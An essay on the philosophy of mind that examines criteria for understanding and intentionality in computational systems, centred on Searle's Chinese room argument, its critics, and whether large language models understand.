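# Criteria for Understanding and Intentionality in Computational Systems

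## What a criterion of machine understanding has to do

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a computer could understand anything or could only behave as though it did. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a human being in typed conversation. By the late 1970s some researchers were claiming that their programs understood simple stories in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts how John Searle set out to refute a claim of this kind in 1980. Large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues, can now converse on almost any subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether such models understand what they read and write.

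The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued in his Chinese room argument of 1980 that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. *Rationality in Action* (2001) describes a "gap", the experience that our reasons do not fix our decisions and our decisions do not fix our actions. This gap would leave room for free rational agency if the brain matched the experience. Whether either proposal can support a principled criterion for telling which systems understand, or act with intention, depends on what such a criterion would have to do.

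### Understanding, intentionality and intention

Someone who reads a cake recipe and knows what it requires understands the recipe. Her belief that the oven is hot has intentionality because it is about the oven. Her plan to bake on Sunday is an intention.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which covers far more than doing things on purpose. Even the name "Zeus" has intentionality, although there is no Zeus, because it purports to be about something (Speaks, 2007, *Intentionality*). Intentions are one kind of intentional state, alongside beliefs, hopes and fears. They differ from beliefs in their role in producing action and in what philosophers call direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains direction of fit with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list. A shopper whose purchases don't match the list has bought the wrong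 things, whereas a detective whose list of those purchases doesn't match them has written the wrong list. An intention is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's.

Intentionality can occur without understanding or intention, and each of those can occur without the other. A road map is about streets, but it understands and intends nothing. A reader may understand a recipe perfectly and have no plan to cook. A dog at the door may well intend to go out, though it could not understand a paragraph about doors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the parallel possibility of a robot with a dog's beliefs and desires and no grasp of human language. So deciding whether a system has intentions does not settle whether it understands, or the reverse. Both require intentionality, though. To understand a sentence, a system needs states that are about whatever the sentence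 is about, and to intend an action, it needs a state that is about the action. This is why so much of the debate concerns aboutness.

### Where meaning comes from

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form; semantics is what the symbols mean. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, describes a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?". The computer produces this answer by applying rules to the shapes of the symbols. In Searle's view, it doesn't know that "4" means 4, or that it means anything.

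The printed "4" means four to anyone who reads it. Philosophers distinguish derived intentionality, which users and interpreters give to a thing, from original intentionality, which a state has in its own right. Ink on paper and the needle of a fuel gauge have the derived kind. Speaks defines original intentionality as the kind that other intentional phenomena do not explain, and human thought is the usual candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that people could think about percentages before they had agreed on a sign for them. The thought therefore does not seem to get its content from social agreement the way the sign does.

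Searle also calls original intentionality "intrinsic", a term that need not place it beyond physical explanation. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which applies definitions based on Searle's to language models, allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp division between original and borrowed intentionality because, he argues, natural selection produced our own. If he is right, a person's meanings and a machine's borrowed ones differ less than Searle supposes.

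Functionalism is the view that a state is the mental state it is because of what it does in a system, not because of what the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example. Pain might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire to be rid of the state. It also tends to cause wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire intervenes. In humans, some kind of neural activity may play that role. If something made of silicon played it in a Martian, then on this view the Martian would be in pain too.

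A program is one way of specifying causal roles. For each internal state and input, it specifies the next state and the machine's output. A physical system that runs this abstract program implements it, and very different systems can implement the same program. "Strong AI" is Searle's name for the claim that running the right program is by itself enough for understanding and other mental states. (He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.) A functionalist can reject strong AI, because the causal role of a state may include its connections with things outside the machine, which a program alone does not determine.

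### Criterion and evidence

A criterion, as we use the term here, is a condition that makes it true that a system understands or intends, while evidence gives us reason to think that it does. For example, being H₂O makes a liquid water, while being clear and falling from the sky is evidence that it is water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that our everyday ability to recognise water does not make us experts on what water fundamentally is, and that the same may be true of our ability to recognise beliefs and desires.

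Searle relies on this distinction in answering the common objection that behaviour is our only way of knowing that other people understand, so we should also attribute understanding to a computer that behaves as well. He replies that the problem is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He even grants that it would be rational to ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a human being, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Fluent conversation may therefore be strong evidence of understanding in one kind of system and weak evidence in another, depending on what else could have produced it. It would be conclusive only if understanding consisted in behaving that way.

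### Searle's standard, and the thermostat

In his 1980 paper, Searle holds that any theory of mind must distinguish mental systems from nonmental ones by something in the systems themselves. If the distinction depended on the observer, he argues, anyone could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental. The theory therefore cannot make mentality observer-relative like money, which exists only because people treat certain things as money.

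His target was John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) says that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave the thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs this vocabulary to study thermostats and that he was defending it partly as a provocation. But he found it natural enough when his own house overheated upstairs and he wondered which thermostat "mistakenly believed" that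 something was too cold, though the cause turned out to be a stuck valve rather than either thermostat.

Searle took the remark literally. He objected that real beliefs have propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, the circumstances that would make them true. They can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. If the thermostat has beliefs in that sense, he argued, then so do the telephone and the adding machine, minds are everywhere, and the theory no longer draws the distinction it was supposed to explain. He then asserted, explicitly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as humans having beliefs and thermostats lacking them, so any theory that denies this is false.

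This reply reasonably requires a theory to sort systems into mental and nonmental, but its claim that the thermostat must be nonmental is a judgement about one case. McCarthy's approach does sort systems. It favours ascribing no beliefs to stones, and he found it hard to ascribe any to cars, which are more complicated than thermostats. Searle has a stronger point in asking that the distinction lie in the systems themselves. McCarthy calls his reasons for ascribing beliefs epistemological, meaning that they concern what observers with limited knowledge can find out and predict. He did not think observers could ascribe beliefs however they pleased, since he expected that no two radically different ascriptions would fit a practical system equally well. But showing that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a machine is not enough to establish that the machine has them.

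On the strictest reading of "in the systems", a theory could not let content depend on a system's surroundings or past. Searle's argument requires only that the distinction hold independently of anyone's interpretation, and facts about a system's surroundings and past are independent in this way. This looser reading rules out fewer theories in advance. Shea (2013), for example, holds in *Naturalising Representational Content* that content can be a real property of a system partly because of how the system connects with its environment.

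The linguist Noam Chomsky has remarked that nobody looks for the true criterion of the electrical or the mark of the chemical, and he sees no more reason to look for one of the mental. This is a fair objection to looking for one feature common to pains and arithmetical beliefs, but it has less force against the narrower question of whether a particular machine understands a particular sentence.

### Three further requirements

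A criterion must not be circular. "A system understands a word when it grasps what the word means" is true but uninformative, because grasping a meaning is the thing to be explained. According to Shea, a naturalistic account of content must connect it in an illuminating way with properties that are not semantic, mental or normative, though it need not reduce content to them. Circularity is sometimes harder to spot. If a fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because showing that level is its function, it has this function because an engineer intended it to, and an intention is already an intentional state. An account of original intentionality that appeals to functions therefore needs functions with some other source, such as natural selection. Not everyone accepts the requirement. Readers often credit Franz Brentano, who brought the notion of intentionality into modern philosophy in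 1874, with the view that nothing non-intentional can explain it. Someone who holds that view still needs a way to tell which machines have intentionality.

A criterion must also allow for misrepresentation, in which a state is about something but gets it wrong. The simplest causal theory, on which an inner state represents cats if and only if it is always caused by the presence of a cat, cannot do this. Suppose Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat. A fox has now caused the state, so by the theory the state cannot represent cats. At best it represents something like "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan's thought true, since a small fox was there. Every other mistake would become a truth in the same way. The problem also arises outside human thought. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* gives the case of a honeybee's dance that represents nectar 250 metres away in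 the direction of the sun. If there is no nectar there, the dance is incorrect, and a theory of content has to explain how such errors are possible. Likewise, a criterion of understanding should allow for misunderstanding by distinguishing a system that misreads a question from one that does not read at all.

Finally, a criterion should apply to cases that nobody has settled in advance. "A system understands if it is relevantly like a human being" fits every case we already agree on, but it can't settle any others until someone specifies the relevant likeness. A criterion need not give a quick or sharp verdict. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and reports that he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. But a criterion should make clear which facts about a system would count. An intuition about thermostats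 may be enough to reject a proposal, but it gives little guidance on a machine about which intuitions conflict.

### Five test cases

The thermostat example comes from McCarthy. The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. Its state tracks the temperature and controls the furnace, and a system could hardly do less and still be described as having beliefs. McCarthy allowed that the thermostat may believe the room is too cold, but even he wrote that we need not say it understands the concept "too cold".

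Most people readily ascribe intentionality to dogs, even though dogs lack language. Searle says we do this because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that their eyes, noses and skin are made of much the same stuff as ours. A criterion should explain what these two facts are evidence of. If it made language a condition of having any intentional states, it would exclude dogs.

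In the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following English rules for matching symbols by their shapes, and the answers pass for a native speaker's. Both the person and the whole system of person, rules and paper are candidates for understanding, and a criterion has to be applied to each separately.

Researchers at Yale raised the case of the robot as an objection to Searle. A computer inside the robot receives input from a television camera and controls its arms and legs, so that it can walk about and hammer nails. Unlike the room, the robot has causal contact with the things its symbols are supposed to be about. Because it moves and does things, it is also a much better test of criteria for intention than the thermostat or the room.

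A language model trained on text is the least settled of the five cases. Training adjusted a vast number of numerical values until the model predicted text well, whereas people wrote the rules by hand for the programs Searle had in mind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits such models with functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. A criterion would have to settle whether functional understanding is understanding or only resembles it. The same paper notes that the products people use surround the model with tools, document retrieval, external memory and loops that feed the effects of its outputs back to it as inputs. The test case is the bare model, which takes in text and produces text. A model that can operate equipment and register the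 results is already partway to being the robot, and may call for a different verdict.

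## The Chinese room and the question of who fails to understand

### Schank's story programs

Searle designed the Chinese room to test programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written in the 1970s. People who understand a story can answer questions about things it leaves out, and Schank's group wanted a computer to do the same. In one of Searle's two examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. In the other, a man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. Readers will say that the first man didn't eat his hamburger and the second did, though neither story mentions eating.

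Schank's programs could answer such questions because they contained a "script", a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Customers ordinarily eat after the food arrives and before the bill does, so a program with this information can infer that the customer ate when a story follows the routine but doesn't mention the meal. According to Searle, partisans of strong AI concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how human beings understand stories.

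Searle was attacking the claim, which he found in the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people. Schank's own claim was more guarded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1978 he said his program SAM understood a story in the sense that it could build a connected chain of causes representing what had happened. A program can meet that definition without knowing what a hamburger is. By 2015 Schank was denying that any computer could understand what someone told it.

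### Inside the room

Searle proposes to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as all minds do according to the theory. He therefore imagines doing a computer's job himself. Some people lock him in a room and give him a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't even confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. They then give him a second batch, with rules in English for correlating its symbols with those in the first. Finally, they give him a third batch, with English instructions for relating its symbols to the earlier ones and choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow all the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols.

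The people outside the room call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols the man returns "answers" and the English rules "the program", but he knows none of this. After a while he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To a reader outside the room, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. This comparison makes the example more persuasive because it holds the person constant. He is conscious, intelligent and attentive in both tasks, but understands only the English.

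Turing had a person stand in for a computer before Searle did. In 1948 he described a "paper machine", a chess program written in English that a person could carry out without knowing how to play chess. Searle used the same device to ask about understanding, and said that the details of the program made no difference. Jack Copeland's *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* corrects a common misreading, in which some commentators suppose that the rule book is a giant table pairing every possible question with an answer. SAM did not work that way, and the misreading makes Searle's argument look weaker than it is, since hardly anyone believes that such a table could understand Chinese. The argument is meant to apply even if the person in the room is following the most sophisticated program anyone ever writes.

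### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a narrow argument, which stays close to the story of the room, from Searle's wider claims about meaning. Let C be a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and let a computing system be anything that can run a program, human beings included. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any computing system running C thereby understands Chinese.
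2. I could run C without thereby understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" matters because a native speaker of Chinese who ran C would understand Chinese anyway. Strong AI makes a claim about every system that runs the program, so a single system that ran it and understood nothing would refute the claim.

The difficulty is that the word "I" in premise 2 is ambiguous. The person in the room, the operator, carries out the steps of C. But C also needs the rule book, the stored symbols and the scraps of paper that hold intermediate results, so a defender of strong AI can say that the operator and these materials together run C. Premise 2 could mean that the operator can carry out C without understanding Chinese, which the story gives us good reason to believe. Or it could mean that the whole system can run C without understanding Chinese, but we know nothing from the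 story about the whole system except that its answers are excellent. The conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same thing, so if strong AI is a claim about systems, the operator's ignorance is not yet a counterexample to it.

Advocates of strong AI had themselves been unclear about whether the computer or the program was supposed to understand. The title of Schank's 1978 paper credited the computer with understanding, while in the text he credited the program.

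Searle admits that the argument also does not disprove the claim that programs explain human understanding. He allows that understanding English may consist of manipulating more symbols in more complicated ways. He says only that the example makes this seem incredible and that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

### The systems reply and the memorised program

Before Searle published his argument, critics at Berkeley told him that although the operator doesn't understand the story, the system of operator, rules, paper and stored symbols does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this objection as a charge that the example directs our attention to the wrong agent.

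Copeland objects more cautiously that Searle's conclusion does not follow. We can't infer that the system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the operator doesn't, just as we can't infer that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea from the fact that its cleaner hasn't. The operator is one part of the machinery, so asking him shows only whether he understands. Copeland does not claim that the system understands Chinese, and in the case of SAM he thinks that it doesn't.

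Searle answers that the operator could memorise the rules and all the Chinese symbols, do every calculation in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle concludes that if the operator doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

The last step needs a principle that Searle never states. Copeland formulates it roughly as the claim that if a person cannot do something, then no part of that person can do it. The argument is valid with this principle added, but Copeland thinks the principle is false. He imagines AI researchers who kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain without damaging any of his abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with past and future. The researchers type in formulas,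 the patch of brain tissue works out the proofs, and the results appear on a screen. The man understands none of the results and can't prove the theorems himself, even though a part of him can.

Searle could reply that the kidnapped man can now prove theorems of tense logic after all, since part of him does. But then Searle could no longer rely on his own example, because if we can disregard the kidnapped man's sincere denial, we can also disregard the operator's denial that he understands Chinese.

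Saying that the operator has become the system doesn't help either, because he has a childhood, a command of English and opinions about hamburgers, none of which belongs to the program for Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both David Cole and Ned Block compare the result to multiple personality, with two persons in one head.

Copeland's kidnapped man takes no part in the proofs, which pass from the brain tissue straight to the screen, whereas Searle's operator consciously performs every step himself. So a defender of Searle could give up the general principle and keep a narrower one: if a person consciously carries out every step of a process, then the person understands whatever the process understands. The tense-logic story is no counterexample to this, but the narrower principle isn't obvious either. Someone can check every line of a long calculation and have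 no idea what it is for, and the two sides disagree about whether anything other than the operator could grasp the point of his work. Searle would have to argue for the principle, which he only assumes in the memorising story.

### One program, two people

According to the virtual mind reply, a running program may create a new subject, distinct from both the operator and the whole system. So if the operator isn't the one who understands, we may not have to attribute the understanding to the rules and paper instead. Similarly, a video game console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese alongside a stupid one who speaks only English, but it would be a mistake to call the console itself clever, stupid or bilingual.

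Versions of this reply appeared in 1980 among the commentaries printed with Searle's paper. Maudlin (1989) quotes several of them in *Computation and Consciousness*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, considered a mind split so that one part only does "causal housekeeping" for the other. He supposed that each part would have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher also drew the comparison with multiple personality.

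Maudlin's example replaces understanding with pain. Suppose someone claims that running a certain program always produces a toothache, and a man runs it by shuffling cards. Even if the claim were true, nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt, because the toothache wouldn't be his. The man's lack of pain is therefore no evidence against the claim, and Maudlin thinks Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no better as evidence against understanding. Searle assumes that any understanding the card-shuffling produced would belong to the same self as the man's other experiences. David Chalmers likewise describes the operator as a kind of "demon" who only keeps the causal process going. In his view, there could be "two mental systems realized within the same physical space".

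Cole supports the reply by considering what the room would be asked in an ordinary conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about the operator, because his height, breakfast, memories and opinions have no influence on what comes out of the room. So if the answers express anyone's beliefs, they express the beliefs of someone other than the operator.

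He then imagines a single large program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, with no information passing between the two halves. The personality and memories revealed in the Chinese answers are quite different from those in the Korean answers, and each speaker denies knowing any of the other's language. The same operator runs the whole program. *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (Rapaport, 1990) sets out the reasoning formally. Here P is the Chinese speaker, Q is the Korean speaker and S is the operator.

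- P ≠ Q, because they have different knowledge and memories.
- P = S if and only if Q = S, because the operator is related to both in the same way.
- If S were identical with both, P and Q would be identical with each other, which they are not.
- So S is neither P nor Q.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that there are two people. Searle could reply that the operator is the only person in the room, and that P and Q are like two characters in a novel, whose different memories don't make them real. Cole can still make the limited claim that if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that someone isn't the operator. The operator's failure to understand Chinese therefore doesn't show that nobody understands it.

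Rapaport, who sympathises with Cole, thinks that identity is the wrong relation to ask about. The operator *implements* P and Q, and one thing can implement two others without making them identical. So even if the operator isn't P, he might understand Chinese by implementing P. Rapaport believes that he does, without knowing it. He compares the operator to a student who computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers by following complicated instructions, though she has never heard of greatest common divisors.

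The example works for computing because we count someone as computing a function if she reliably produces its values. Understanding a sentence ordinarily takes more. A person who understands "The hamburger was burned" knows that it is about a hamburger, and the operator doesn't know this. Rapaport can say that the operator understands in some weaker sense, but proponents of strong AI promised the kind of understanding the operator has of English.

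### Reasons to think that the system understands

So far the critics have shown that the system *might* understand, but Searle complains that they have given no reason to think it does. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* describes how Block divides the systems reply into two components. The negative component is that we can't infer from the operator's failure to understand Chinese that the system fails too, and the positive one is that the system does understand it. Searle's charge that his opponents beg the question is aimed at the positive component, and even Copeland agrees that it succeeds there. The only evidence that the system understands is that a program connects its inputs to the right outputs, and Searle offered the example to cast doubt on that kind of evidence.

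Some critics told Searle that the operator who memorises everything contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This fairly describes what the *operator* knows about Chinese, but Searle again begs the question by assuming that it also describes the subsystem.

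Searle also argues that the systems reply leads to absurdity. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between are enough for understanding, he sees no principled way to deny understanding to the stomach, the heart and the liver. An obvious objection is that the stomach's input is food rather than Chinese. Searle answers that the symbols carry information only for the programmers and interpreters outside the room, who could treat food as information too. But defenders of strong AI don't claim that every program produces understanding. For the example to count against them, Searle would need a stomach that ran C. Whether something can run C merely because someone describes it that way is a separate dispute about implementation.

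The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has defended Searle against both replies. He regards the appeal to "the system" as hand-waving that assumes enough extra complexity or speed must produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Harnad, like Searle in his later work, ties understanding to consciousness, and specifically to what it feels like to understand. If understanding requires such a feeling, anyone who claims the room understands Chinese has to claim that a feeling the operator lacks exists somewhere among the papers. That is harder to believe than that the system can use Chinese correctly. But the 1980 argument does not supply the premise that understanding requires feeling.

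The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objects to the virtual mind on similar grounds. Searle had imagined a gym full of English speakers carrying out the program together, and Penrose enlarges the group to the population of India. He finds it very implausible that their work should produce a disembodied understanding that has no effect on their own consciousness. This is close to the narrower principle that Searle needs, but Penrose gives no argument for it beyond suggesting that we should find its denial incredible.

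Cole argues against Searle's conclusion with a thought experiment in which each of your neurons is conscious and can think, but only in Chinese. The neurons notice chemicals washing over them and squirt chemicals at their neighbours. They would find it absurd that this added up to someone who understands English, but they would be wrong, because you do.

Searle introduced the gym to address neural networks, in which many simple units excite and inhibit one another and no one writes the rules. He argued that an ordinary computer can simulate any such network, so the operator in the room could too, and would still understand no Chinese. Copeland objects that this argument again infers that the system doesn't understand from the fact that the operator doesn't. He also objects that it infers that a network lacks understanding because a simulation of it does. Searle himself has pointed out that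 a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. By the same reasoning, a simulation of a network might lack understanding even if the network had it.

The point about simulation does little to defend the language model among our test cases against the room argument. Such models normally run as arithmetic on digital computers. A person who did the same arithmetic with pencil and paper would be running the model, and Copeland accepts that an exact simulation of a computation is itself that computation. If the room argument fails against language models, the reason is that the person doing the arithmetic is not the model.

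In 2005 Christian Kaernbach tried to settle the question of virtual minds by experiment. He had people learn the arithmetic of a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing (except by zero) always gives another number in the set. He replaced the numbers with letters, so the participants saw only rules for combining letters. They worked first from a table and eventually from memory, like Searle's operator when he leaves the room. They mastered the rules but didn't report any knowledge of what the letters meant.

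Kaernbach then looked for understanding that the participants might have had but could not report. He compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the task was about. The two patterns were quite strongly correlated, but he found no evidence of hidden understanding. He traced the similarity to memory load and to the way one response can prime another, both of which depend on the form of the task and not on its meaning.

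This is evidence that people don't unconsciously absorb the meaning of a small set of rules by practising them. It bears much less on the virtual mind reply, because nobody had suggested that memorising some arithmetic would create a second person. Defenders of that reply are talking about a program rich enough to hold a conversation and express its own personality.

### Intuition and speed

Searle says it is "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand the Chinese stories. Larry Hauser accuses him of moving too quickly from how things seem to how they are. People normally know whether they understand a language, but the operator is in an unusual position, and he might understand Chinese without the usual awareness that he does.

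Hauser is right that introspection can mislead, but Searle's premise that the operator doesn't understand Chinese doesn't rest only on intuition or the operator's own report. The operator can't translate any of his answers into English. If someone passes him a note in Chinese warning that the building is on fire, he will compose a suitable reply and stay at his desk. The Chinese task has no connection with his other beliefs or his desires, so even a functionalist has reason to deny that *he* understands Chinese.

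The claim that the whole system fails to understand depends much more on intuition. Block objected in 1980 that the argument draws its force from intuitions that certain things do not think, and that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions. Our concept of understanding might have to change if some robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. Steven Pinker mentions a science-fiction story in which aliens learn that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that humans think. Maudlin admits to an intuition that windmills and old beer cans can't be conscious, however cleverly they are connected, but he can't find a reason to give it any weight. He finds it incomprehensible that water moving through pipes could give rise to a toothache, but just as incomprehensible that impulses in neurons could.

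One possible source of the intuition is the room's slowness. A person working through such a program by hand might need months to produce an answer, though we tend to imagine minutes. Pinker borrows a comparison from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Pinker suggests that Searle has similarly slowed computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

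Dennett goes further and makes speed part of intelligence. He argues that a creature that can't work out the relevant features of its surroundings in time to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it is. If he is right, a fast computer might have something that the operator and his paper lack, even though both run the same program, and we couldn't draw conclusions about the computer from the room.

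Maudlin disagrees. Slowing a computer's clock by any amount doesn't change the computation. He imagines a machine that completes one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 with its parts scattered far apart. Anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for a conscious experience must accept that this machine would have one, spread over billions of years. Maudlin calls this "exceedingly odd", but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection. His paper's main argument is that no computational theory of consciousness can succeed, so he is not trying to protect the computational view.

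Maudlin seems to me to have the better case on understanding. Speed clearly matters in Dennett's test, which concerns survival in a changing environment, but a reader who took a year over a letter might understand it perfectly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. If Maudlin is right, defenders of strong AI can't dismiss the room because it is slow. They have to say that a man with a pencil, given enough centuries, could produce the same understanding as any computer running the same program.

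### The operator and the system

The narrow argument does establish that someone can carry out every step of a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese. Following a program is therefore not sufficient for *whatever follows it* to understand. This rules out any version of strong AI that credits understanding to the processor, the component of a computer that executes its instructions. The conclusion applies equally to the chips that run a language model or control a robot, if the only reason for crediting them with understanding is that they execute the program.

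The argument leaves open whether the system, or a mind that the system might create, understands. Shaffer, in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), argues that the usual systems replies beg the question but that a weaker one works, because there are possible worlds in which understanding emerges from sufficiently complex symbol manipulation. If so, Searle can't rule out understanding in the system by pointing to the operator's ignorance. The possibility of such worlds would not vindicate strong AI, however, because if understanding emerges in some worlds and not in others, something besides the program must make the difference.

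Neither side has yet offered a criterion for understanding. Defenders of the virtual mind say that a running program might create someone who understands, but they don't say which programs would do so or what would make it true that one had. Searle needs a reason to deny understanding to every system that merely runs a program, whoever or whatever carries out the steps. He believes the principle that syntax is not enough for semantics gives him one. If that principle holds for running programs, it applies to the system as much as to the operator, so Searle's argument doesn't need the operator to memorise the rule book.

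## Whether a running program is only syntax

### The three premises

In 1984 Searle turned the principle about syntax into an explicit argument in the Reith Lectures, a series of talks for the BBC. Searle (1984), in *Minds, Brains and Science*, sets it out as follows:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, and specifically semantic ones.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
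4. So no program is sufficient, by itself, to give a system a mind.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, words the third premise more strongly, saying that syntax is "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics". The first part, that meaning does not consist in syntax, already follows if syntax doesn't guarantee meaning, so the argument needs only the weaker wording. The Chinese room now serves only to support the third premise.

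Few people reject the second premise. When someone wonders whether interest rates will fall, her thought is about interest rates. But some of Searle's opponents say that brains, too, only manipulate symbols. And if Dennett is right about original intentionality, the premise is true but doesn't distinguish people from computers.

The first premise is true of programs. Under a typical rule, a machine that is in a certain state and reads a certain symbol erases the symbol, prints another and moves one square along its tape. The rule identifies the symbol by its form and doesn't mention its meaning. But Searle also makes a different claim, that a *computer* "has a syntax, but no semantics". A typesetter's instructions identify letters by shape and position, yet the resulting page is still about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey makes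 this point against Searle, arguing that the objects a computation works on can have meanings even though the specification of the computation doesn't mention them. Searle would reply, correctly, that the printed page has only derived intentionality. That shows the page's meaning came from somewhere other than the typesetter's instructions, but it doesn't show that something specified by its form can't have a meaning. So the first premise supports the conclusion that a program doesn't supply a mind *by itself*, but not the stronger conclusion that a machine running a program has only syntax.

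### The luminous room

The magnet in the dark room, which Pinker used to make a point about speed, comes from an attack on the third premise. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, ask us to imagine that someone had argued as follows soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
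3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

The critic supports the third step by pointing out that the moving magnet leaves the room dark. The magnet moves too slowly to light it, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Maxwell could have insisted that the room did contain a very feeble kind of light, but he would have been laughed at. He would have done better to reply that the third step assumes what the critic has to prove, and that only further research on light and electromagnetism could settle the matter.

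Churchland and Churchland think that defenders of classical AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by writing rules for manipulating symbols, should answer Searle in the same way. They estimate that his third premise carries 90 per cent of the weight of his conclusion. They object to his argument even though they agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also expected classical AI to fail, but because it performed poorly at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects.

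Searle replies that the two cases are not alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists explained light by describing those effects. Zeros and ones have no physical properties of their own, so there is nothing more to discover about them. He also denies begging the question, because he regards the third premise as a logical truth. He imagines that the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while someone looking in at the window decides they are predictions about the stock market. Searle asks which of these meanings the system is "giving off". The symbols and rules are the same on every reading, so he concludes that they can't determine which reading is correct.

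This is a better argument than the room because it doesn't rely on anyone's intuition about what the man or the system understands. A simple electronic gate shows that the problem is real, even if one doubts that a long Chinese conversation could be read as a sensible game of chess. The gate has two inputs, and it puts out 7 volts if both are at 7 volts and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts means "true" and 4 means "false", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". If 7 volts means "false" and 4 means "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the gate computes "or". Both readings fit everything the gate does and everything it would do with other inputs.

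We need more information to choose between the readings, such as what the gate is connected to or what it is for. The third premise is therefore plausible if "syntax" means the form of the symbols and the rules for handling them, considered apart from everything else. It is much less plausible if the term also covers symbols with regular causal relations to hamburgers and restaurants. Churchland and Churchland describe the assumption behind classical AI as one about syntactic elements "appropriately connected to inputs and outputs", so even the programme Searle was attacking did not rely on form alone.

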